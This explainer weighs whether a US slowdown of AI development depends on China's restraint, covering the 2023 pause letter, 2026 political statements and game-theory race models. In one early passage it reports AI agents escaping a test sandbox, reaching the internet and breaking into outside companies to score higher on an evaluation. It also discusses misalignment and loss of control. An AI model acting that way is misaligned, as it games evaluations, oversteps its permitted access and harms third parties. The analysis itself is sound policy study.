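# Whether a US decision to slow AI development depends on what China does

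## What is the argument that the US can slow AI only if China does?

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many researchers think these systems are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them, and want development to slow. The heads of several leading American companies came to agree during 2026. The usual reply in Washington is that the US can slow only if China does too, because otherwise China would carry on and take the lead. Critics made this argument against the best-known proposal for a pause in 2023, and President Donald Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made it again in September 2026. The argument combines several separate claims, and people who accept some or all of them support quite different policies.

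### Why slow AI, and what slowing means

The concern is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two problems that worry researchers most when combined. Misalignment is the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that appear only once the system has more autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so each generation may build the next one faster than people could. Together they could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests.

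Disclosures in the summer of 2026 made this less abstract. In June Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the industry's change of mood to events like these. A slowdown would give people time to find out how to test such systems, secure them, and set up some form of outside oversight.

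A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, up to and including a halt. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, described three forms: reducing the general speed of progress, for instance by cutting funding; moving effort from riskier work to safer work; and stopping particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Pacing, the preferred term in 2026, means a slowdown in which development continues but safety work gets time to keep up. A pause is a temporary full stop to building more capable AI, during which existing systems such as chatbots stay in use. Unilateral restraint means that either the US or China does any of these things without a matching commitment from the other.

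The debate is about China because no third country is thought to be close. New Savanna's *America and China have different attitudes about and approaches to AI* (2026) excerpts a New York Times conversation in which the columnist Ross Douthat called the US and China "really the only two countries that matter right now" for the future of AI. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks a commitment by both would be enough to start with and would sway others. It is less clear that the two are in a race. Douthat's guest, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, finds the word hard to apply because their goals for AI differ so much. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

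### From the pause letter to the White House

Grace's essay already listed this objection first among the reasons people gave for not slowing AI. She took it from the blogger Scott Alexander. According to the argument, if people worried about safety slow AI down, they will mostly slow the US. People elsewhere will then "get to be the ones whose competence determines whether the world is destroyed", and their values will also shape whatever future remains.

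The idea of slowing down reached the general public three months later, on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. The letter did not mention China, but others soon did. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", though he said in the same interview that concerns about AI might be understated (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*).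 In May, Fortune (2023) reported that Bill Gates had argued against a pause in terms of good guys and bad guys.

A Microsoft executive told a Vox reporter that Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". The journalist Robert Wright opened Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* with that remark, called this reasoning the "Because China" argument, and gave two replies. First, China had just issued AI rules stricter than any under discussion in the US or Europe, which made it an odd example of a country racing ahead regardless. Second, he thought rivalry with China was itself a reason for care, because America would have lost if fast and careless AI development threw its society into chaos while China stayed stable.

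*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argues that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building AI that nobody can control. No pause followed. Six months after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, who had organised it, was putting his hopes in a British summit on AI safety. He told Axios that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role there (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023).

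By 2026 some of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown were asking for one. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later the count was 1,224, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which reproduces the text. The signatories were a small share of the companies' workforces, roughly one in ten at Anthropic and one in thirty at OpenAI, but they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

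The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of them do not want a pause but would like the option of one. They are turning to the government because, they say, each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The statement treats companies and countries alike, but the US government can require American companies to slow down together and has no such power over China.

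In June Bessent, who manages the administration's relationship with China on AI, called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faces in the field, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he told an audience in Washington that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that if China pulled away "nothing else would matter", including the US defence budget. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* interpreted his remarks as aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

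On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day, he said the US was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* also reports that he blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen, and suggested that winning would help with the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he called the warnings "a hoax" on 14 September.

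The argument that the danger from AI is a hoax is separate from the argument about China. If the danger is a hoax, the US has no reason to slow AI development, whatever China does. The argument about China matters only to someone who takes the danger seriously, as Schmidt did in 2023. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, seems to take it seriously too. He told reporters both that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away" and that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

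The administration's position on China is also hard to reconcile with what its officials have said about voluntary slowdowns. David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the chief executives that if they were so worried, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Bessent said much the same in an interview with Axios, in which he also said that the US could not let the Chinese overtake it, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the American models at the frontier, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. If those three chose to slow down, the American lead (how far in time the best US systems are ahead of the best Chinese ones) would shrink just as it would under a government order.

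Bessent has since combined the warnings with diplomacy. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he was preparing a dialogue with Beijing on shared risks while the two countries continued to compete.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. China would not slow its AI development just because the US did.
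2. China would then catch up with the US or overtake it.
3. That would be worse than the danger the slowdown reduces, or it would bring the same danger anyway.
4. No enforceable agreement between the two countries can remove the problem.

Public statements rarely contain all four premises. Bessent's "China won't pause" is premise 1, and his "nothing else would matter" is the first half of premise 3. Schmidt assumes premise 1 and combines premises 2 and 3 when he says that a pause would simply benefit China.

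Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because China could keep working at full effort and still make slower progress. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying American models, slower progress on the leading American models would leave Chinese developers less to copy. Bessent himself told the House Financial Services Committee that Chinese developers "distill" American models, meaning that they train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and he called "distill" a polite word for stealing. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he also stressed the American lead in advanced chips.

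People leave premise 4 unsaid more often than the others, and much of the debate goes wrong there. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, one speaker proposes a pause by both countries, with monitoring on both sides, and the other keeps answering that America must not pause alone. The dialogue is a caricature, but Alexander supports it with quotations. The campaign group PauseAI asks primarily for an international treaty, and says that China must sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is to have enough major powers willing to stop that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the US and China, then everyone else. Premises 1 to 3 don't count against any of these proposals. Anyone who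 opposes them because of China has to argue that Beijing would refuse, that it would sign and cheat, or that nobody could tell whether it was cheating.

People who worry about China draw three main conclusions from these premises, and each needs a different set.

| Conclusion | (1) China would not slow in reply | (2) China would catch up | (3) That outweighs the benefit | (4) No agreement is possible |
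|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow | Needed | Needed, or at least that any loss of lead is costly | Needed | Needed |
| Slow only together | Needed | Needed, or at least that any loss of lead is costly | Needed | Must be false |
| Slow no further than the lead allows | Needed to set the limit | Needed only for slowdowns longer than the lead | Needed to set the limit | Can be true or false |

"Never slow" is the most demanding position because it needs all four premises. Premises 1 to 3 rule out slowing unilaterally, and premise 4 rules out slowing jointly, so doubt about any one of them is enough to question it. Someone who rejects only premise 4 is left with "slow only together". That is a reason to start negotiating, and it does not support a government that cites China as its reason for refusing to negotiate.

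The third conclusion depends on the length of the slowdown. If the US were six months ahead, a three-month slowdown would leave it in front even if China did not slow down. The Future of Life Institute made an early form of this argument in 2023, when it replied that six months was not long enough for others to catch up. People now speak of "burning" the lead. Supporters have to believe that a smaller lead is nearly as good as a larger one, as long as some lead remains. Opponents can answer that nobody knows the size of the lead to within a few months, and that the US can use it only once and should save it for when the systems are most dangerous. Mowshowitz, who favours preparing to slow down, does not expect the US to be willing to burn the whole lead very often.

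### Security and futility

Premise 3 has an "or" in the middle, and the two halves belong to different arguments.

In the security version of the argument, the danger is that China reaches superintelligence first, or draws level, and uses it to dominate the US militarily or economically. Bessent told the House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". In the futility version, the harm comes from the AI itself. The US holds back, somebody in China builds the uncontrollable system a little later, and the catastrophe happens regardless of which country was ahead. Grace records a blunt form of this argument, that slowing AI is pointless because "you'll probably just die a few years later".

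The security version of the argument depends on how much better off a country would be for reaching superintelligence first rather than second, and on what Beijing would do with that advantage. In 2023, Wright thought a Chinese conquest of America extremely unlikely, and he saw no obvious reason for China to stifle an economy that buys so many of its goods. Grace questions the advantage of coming first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a country that cares only about itself, because the prize may harm the winner.

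None of this bears much on the futility version, which would hold even if China were friendly. That version depends on whether Chinese developers are trying to build superintelligence, whether they could do it soon without American work to follow, whether they would take more or less care than American companies, and what a delay is worth. Grace suspects people have a bad habit of treating any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. A few more months might matter a good deal if safety researchers used them well. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but now thinks AI agents have sped up the best safety researchers so much that an extra six months "might decide how this goes".

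The two versions also read premise 2 differently. The security version concerns China's position relative to the US, so a slowdown that held both countries back equally would not harm US security. The futility version concerns when anyone reaches the dangerous level, regardless of who is ahead. A third country or a rogue company could also reach it, in which case a deal with China would not be enough. Someone who accepts the futility version still has strong reason to want such a deal, since on that view Chinese AI threatens Americans whether or not America races. But someone moved by the security version may hesitate, for fear that China would cheat and come out ahead.

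Many people make both versions of the argument at once, which is reasonable up to a point because nobody knows whether superintelligence will be controllable. But the two versions describe different outcomes, since China can dominate the world with its AI only if it can control that AI, and in the futility version it cannot. The more likely someone thinks loss of control is, the less weight they can give to the advantage of building superintelligence first.

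### A necessary condition, or one consideration among several

The claim that the US can slow AI development only if China does implies that, without Chinese restraint, no level of danger would justify even a brief US slowdown, however long the US lead. A weaker claim is that China's conduct is one of several considerations. It affects how much and for how long the US should slow, but other considerations can outweigh it.

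A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *p* be the amount by which an American slowdown lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, counting catastrophes that begin in either country, and *D* the damage such a catastrophe would do. Let *q* be the amount by which the slowdown raises the probability that China gets to superintelligence first, and *W* the loss to the US from coming second. Leaving aside other costs, such as later medical advances, slowing alone is worthwhile when

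*p* × *D* > *q* × *W*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points (*p*) and raises China's chance of arriving first by 5 (*q*). The US should then slow alone if a catastrophe would be more than two and a half times as bad as coming second (*W*). Someone who is weighing human extinction against a diminished America will easily accept that it would be, but someone who expects coming second to mean a permanent world dictatorship under Beijing may not. In the security version of the argument, *q* and *W* are large. In the futility version, *p* is tiny because China reintroduces whatever risk the US removes. If *p* were 0.2 points instead of 2, a catastrophe would have to be more than twenty-five times as bad as coming second to justify slowing alone.

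If China slows too, *q* falls towards zero, and *p* rises because the slowdown now covers Chinese projects as well. Chinese restraint therefore always strengthens the case for slowing, and both sides of the debate can accept that. But it is a necessary condition only if the right-hand side of the inequality is at least as large as the left for every slowdown the US could undertake alone, including those of a few weeks, where *q* may be close to zero.

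The Pacing the Frontier statement says that countries are under pressure not to slow AI development alone, but it leaves open whether they should give in to that pressure. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It could equally be a trust game, in which both sides would rather hold back together and each races only because it expects the other to.

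## When is it rational to slow down while a rival does not?

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers two standard models of a race between the US and China. In both, each country chooses whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice, and each would rather both held back than both raced. The models differ in what a country wants to do when it expects the other to hold back.

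In a prisoner's dilemma, the US wants to race. The table gives the US payoff first and China's second. Higher is better, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the US whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both held back.

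Reducing the value of racing alone from 12 to 2 is the only change needed to turn this into a trust game, also called a stag hunt, coordination game or trust dilemma.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the trust game, each country does best by matching the other's choice. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but the trust game also has a second, mutual restraint. Which of the two comes about depends on what each country expects the other to do.

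Which game the AI race resembles matters a great deal for premise 4, that no enforceable agreement is possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a treaty that the other is keeping, so the treaty needs penalties, or inspections quick enough to stop a cheater from profiting. In the trust game, neither side wants to cheat if the other complies, so the treaty only has to convince each side that the other is complying. But in both games, a country whose rival is certain to race does best to race too. Calling the AI race a trust game therefore supports the case for the US and China slowing together, but not the case for the US slowing alone.

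### How a race wears away caution

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

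When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ* / (*e* × the number of teams), up to a maximum of 1. If *µ* = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) would then each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. With five teams and the same values of *µ* and *e*, it would be 80%. With two teams, half the enmity and *µ* still at 1, it would be zero.

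In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its margin over the runner-up allows, so a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. A larger lead therefore allows more safety, and close races are the most dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues explain how competitors become careless once they are racing, but their model leaves open whether a country should race at all, because no team in it can decline to. In the model, a fully hostile team also considers a rival's victory just as bad as a disaster, so the model cannot describe bitter rivals who would still much rather lose than see a disaster.

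### Why the race may be a trust game

Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. If so, racing alone would be worth much less than it seems.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this into a full argument. It grants, as supporters of a race usually assume, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. It then identifies three dangers for the country that races.

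- Its rival would have good reason to attack its data centres before the project was finished, because afterwards it would be too late.
- An AI able to overpower a nuclear-armed state would also be able to overpower its makers if they lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that is when control is hardest.
- The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy.

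A country has to get past all three to enjoy its victory. The trust-game table above uses their payoffs, though their own table matches their description only if the first payoff in each cell is the column player's.

A government might build superintelligence that it knows to be dangerous because it fears that a rival will otherwise build it. Suppose the US is about to succeed and puts the chance of losing control at 10%. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers that as disastrous as losing control, whether or not China keeps control. The US then builds, because it sees stopping as the greater risk. But if an agreement could bring the 20% below 10%, the same government would stop.

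With the payoffs in the trust-game table, holding back is the better choice for the US if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will do so too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification, the means of checking compliance, could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That is too optimistic as a general rule, because it depends on their setting the payoff for holding back alone at 0, barely below the 1 for a mutual race. If that payoff is instead −20, to represent an America at the mercy of a Chinese superintelligence, the game is still a trust game, but the US needs to be 72% sure that China will hold back.

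Two other works state exactly when one game turns into the other. In August 2026, a philosophy teacher who writes as ikaxas posted *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* on the forum LessWrong. The post assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence, and that building it brings either victory or catastrophe. Building it while the other side holds back is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the loss from catastrophe divided by the gain from victory. The limit is 50% if the loss and gain are equally large, 10% if the loss is nine times as large, and 1% if it is 99 times as large. The harm of losing to the rival does not affect the limit, because a rival who is holding back cannot win.

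*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares the gain from accelerating alone with the harm that acceleration does to everyone. Suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and a country that keeps to its normal pace has a 20% chance of coming first against one that accelerates. Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance, so accelerating alone raises a country's chance by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 3 and a trust game if it is above 3.

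Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that no agreement could hold even so. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but in Ash's view building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula above, that threshold is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. Ash's fear of a secret Chinese project is still serious. It doesn't make the US want to cheat, but it raises the confidence the US needs, just as the −20 did.

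Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related objection in 2024, arguing that any government worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also see that if it fell months behind, it might never catch up. He thought the temptation to break out of the treaty would be too great in a tight race.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a self-interested country stops. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The paper's model has a leader, a laggard and four quantities.

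- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead, taking account of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), research progress and the size of the economy. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both countries, whichever of them built it. Each then gets −*C*. It can be greater than 1, so catastrophe can be much worse than losing.
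- Uncertainty, *σ*, is about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it works as luck: the higher it is, the less the result depends on capability and haste.

Each country either pauses or races. A country that pauses has a safety level *s* of 1, so there is no catastrophe if it wins. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a judgement by Roussel and colleagues. They note that typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but they chose a higher number because they also count permanent loss of control, and because in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers between 38% and 51% gave outcomes this bad at least a 10% chance. Aditya Sinha, who wrote about the model in The New Indian Express in September, incorrectly called the 15% a survey median.

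Write *P* for the leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. It is 50% when they are level and rises with Δ/*σ*. Racing gives a boost *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which is 1.5 when *σ* is 0.1. Between level countries that is a large boost: one that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time instead of 50%. The leader's best choice then depends on two thresholds (exp is the exponential function). It pauses in response to a pause if

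*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × (1 − *P*) − 1,

and it pauses even though the laggard races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The laggard's thresholds are the same with *P* in place of 1 − *P*. Both thresholds rise with the winner's advantage. They also rise with a country's chance of losing, since a country that would probably win anyway has little to gain from haste. The formulas give these values:

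| Situation | Pauses if the other pauses, when *C* is above | Pauses even if the other races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Level, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 80% chance, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Laggard with a 20% chance, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". Three can occur when the countries are level. In Preemption, where *C* is below 1.6, both race; this world includes the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust, where *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, where *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one country is ahead. The leader does best to pause even alone, while the laggard sees an opportunity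 and races.

Once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79%, Trust disappears. At 80%, both countries race if *C* is below 2.9 and both pause if it is above 3.1, with Subversion in the narrow range between. At 95%, the leader should pause at any positive *C*, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.9. So in this model, a country that is far enough ahead does not need to trust its rival in order to pause, but the rival is hard to persuade to do the same.

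Sinha called Amodei's September plan for pacing "a Subversion document", because Amodei expects China to keep going and relies on chip controls to stop it exploiting an American slowdown. Sinha objects that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that taking away its chips does not make it more afraid. The formulas support this objection and add another difficulty, because raising the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 95% also raises the cost at which the laggard would join a pause, from 3.1 to 3.9. Amodei could reply that the bigger lead makes pausing alone much safer, since a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 81% of the time, compared with 47% with the smaller lead.

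### What the model leaves out

The word "pause" is misleading here, because it means something closer to pacing than to a full stop. A country that pauses in this model can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Pausing alone can be rational only because the pausing country might still win, since the risk depends entirely on how careful the winner was. The safety level sets both the risk of racing and the speed that racing gains. With a 5% risk instead of 15%, evenly matched countries would join a mutual pause only above a *C* of 2.9, up from 1.6. But they would pause alone above 5.2, down from 8.9, because racing would no longer be much faster.

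In this model, each country is a single player making one decision. Real governments face elections and companies with their own interests, and they can slow down by degrees or change their minds. Abraham and colleagues studied a version in which countries choose again each round until someone succeeds, and can punish a partner who speeds up. Restraint lasts more easily when success in any one round is unlikely and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, which suggests that restraint gets harder as superintelligence comes closer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, began with a prisoner's dilemma in which the likely result was mutual sabotage, and found that repeating the game made the rivalry worse.

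The model's biggest limitation is that it gives both countries the same *C*, while governments act on the cost they perceive, which may be far from the true one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite the 2023 pause letter, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the new government institutes for AI safety. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the West. A president who calls the danger a hoax puts the expected cost of catastrophe at about zero, which makes racing the rational choice under the formulas. Even officials who believe in the danger may accept a great deal of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might tolerate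 a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

*W* is also a matter of perception. Sinha reads Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" and Bessent's "nothing else would matter" as claims that *W* is 1, the value least favourable to any pause.

### A simpler example

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. As before, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 1 − *W* and catastrophe is worth −*C*. A country that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, and a country that pauses alone is sure to lose. If both race, the US has an 80% chance of coming first. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if one country races and 25% if both do. A mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each, since the prize is still there to be won. With *W* = 1, the payoffs to the US are:

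| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| US races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.6 − 0.25*C* |

If China pauses, the US should race as long as 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, or *C* is below about 2.3. If China races, a US pause gives up an expected gain of 0.6 (the 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the 80% chance of winning) but lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if *C* is above 6.

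If *C* is below 2.3, racing is best for the US whatever China does. Between 2.3 and 6, pausing is best only if China pauses too, so the claim that the US can slow only if China does is correct in that range. Above 6, pausing is best even if China races. A *C* of 6 means that the drop from losing to catastrophe is six times the drop from winning to losing.

A smaller winner's advantage brings the two thresholds much closer together. With *W* = 0.5 and China racing, the US gets 0.675 − 0.25*C* by racing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* by pausing, so the upper threshold falls from 6 to 2.5. The lower threshold stays at 2.3 because China cannot win if it pauses. American restraint then depends on Chinese restraint only when *C* is between 2.3 and 2.5. The size of the winner's advantage therefore matters as much as how dangerous the AI is.

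The analysis so far covers only the US. If China thought catastrophe as bad as the US does, then with *W* = 1 and a 20% chance of winning, it would stop racing against the US once *C* passed 1.5, and above 2.3 it would pause whatever the US did. The US is stuck at values of *C* between 2.3 and 6 only if China fears catastrophe less than the US does or rates its own chances of winning higher.

In this example, a better chance of winning makes the US less willing to pause alone. If its chance were 50% instead of 80%, the threshold would be 3.75 instead of 6. Roussel and colleagues get the opposite result because in their model a leader can slow down and still win. Here a pause lasts long enough to lose the race, so the country with the better chance gives up more by pausing. Their model is closer to a short slowdown by a country with a long lead, while this example is closer to an open-ended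 American pause. Which one applies depends on how many months ahead the leader is.

### Does American racing add to the danger?

Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one country races or both do, with the other numbers unchanged. If China races, the US gets −0.15*C* by pausing and 0.68 − 0.15*C* by racing. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases. Pausing alone would give up a good chance of winning without reducing the danger, so no value of *C*, however large, justifies it.

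Everything in between depends on how much risk the second racer adds.

| Chance of catastrophe if both race (15% if only China does) | The US should pause alone when *C* is above |
|---|---|
| 25% | 6 |
| 20% | 12.8 |
| 16% | 67 |
| 15% | no value |

In the earlier inequality, *p* is the amount by which an American slowdown lowers the probability of catastrophe while China keeps racing. Much of the literature assumes that *p* is zero. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country accelerating is enough to create the whole risk, so in their basic model the best reply to a racing rival is always to race. They acknowledge that the results would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, though its author adds in a comment that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, mutual pausing could become the only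 equilibrium at high levels of risk. Writers on both sides who agree that nobody should slow down alone are often repeating the assumption that *p* is zero.

If each project had an independent 15% chance of going wrong, and both were completed, the chance that at least one did would be 28%, close to the 25% in the example. This assumes that the first superintelligence leaves the second alone. If the first one instead determines the outcome for everyone, only the care taken by the project that built it matters. The risks may also not be independent. Perhaps the 15% mostly represents the chance that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, in which case the two projects would succeed or fail together and the second would add little risk.

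Competition itself is a better reason to think that American racing adds risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it and makes cooperation on it harder. They also think that American racing could provoke a Chinese race that is not yet under way. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a comfortable margin takes more precautions, so China might be more careful with no rival close behind. If China's risk fell from 15% to 10% once the US stopped, the US should pause alone when *C* is above 4, rather than above 6. A race also increases the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe. None of these sources measures the effect, but it would be surprising if it were zero.

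It could also be negative. If the US is more careful than China, an American victory might prevent a more dangerous Chinese one. Grace described this in 2022 as building a machine that takes control of the world earlier, without destroying it, to prevent one that would. Suppose an American winner would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a Chinese winner 15%. If both race and the US has its 80% chance of winning, the total risk is 11%, compared with 15% if China races alone. An American pause would then make catastrophe more likely, and the more someone feared catastrophe, the stronger their reason to race. Even so, the US should pause if China were willing to pause too and *C* was above 4, which makes this scenario the strongest argument for slowing only together.

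The case depends on the US staying careful under pressure and not driving China to be much more reckless. If a close race pushed China's risk up to 25%, an American winner would have to keep its own below 12.5% to do any good. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the US "cash in" part of it by putting extra work into alignment when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner's plan also includes a slowdown. The lead makes an American victory safer only if the US is willing to give up some of it while China is still racing, which a government that regards any loss of lead as unacceptable would never do.

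## If the US slowed, how soon would China catch up?

Most estimates put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. At their present speed, Chinese developers would catch up in four to eight months if the US halted development, and in eight to sixteen months if it slowed to half speed. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks reasoning similarly that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

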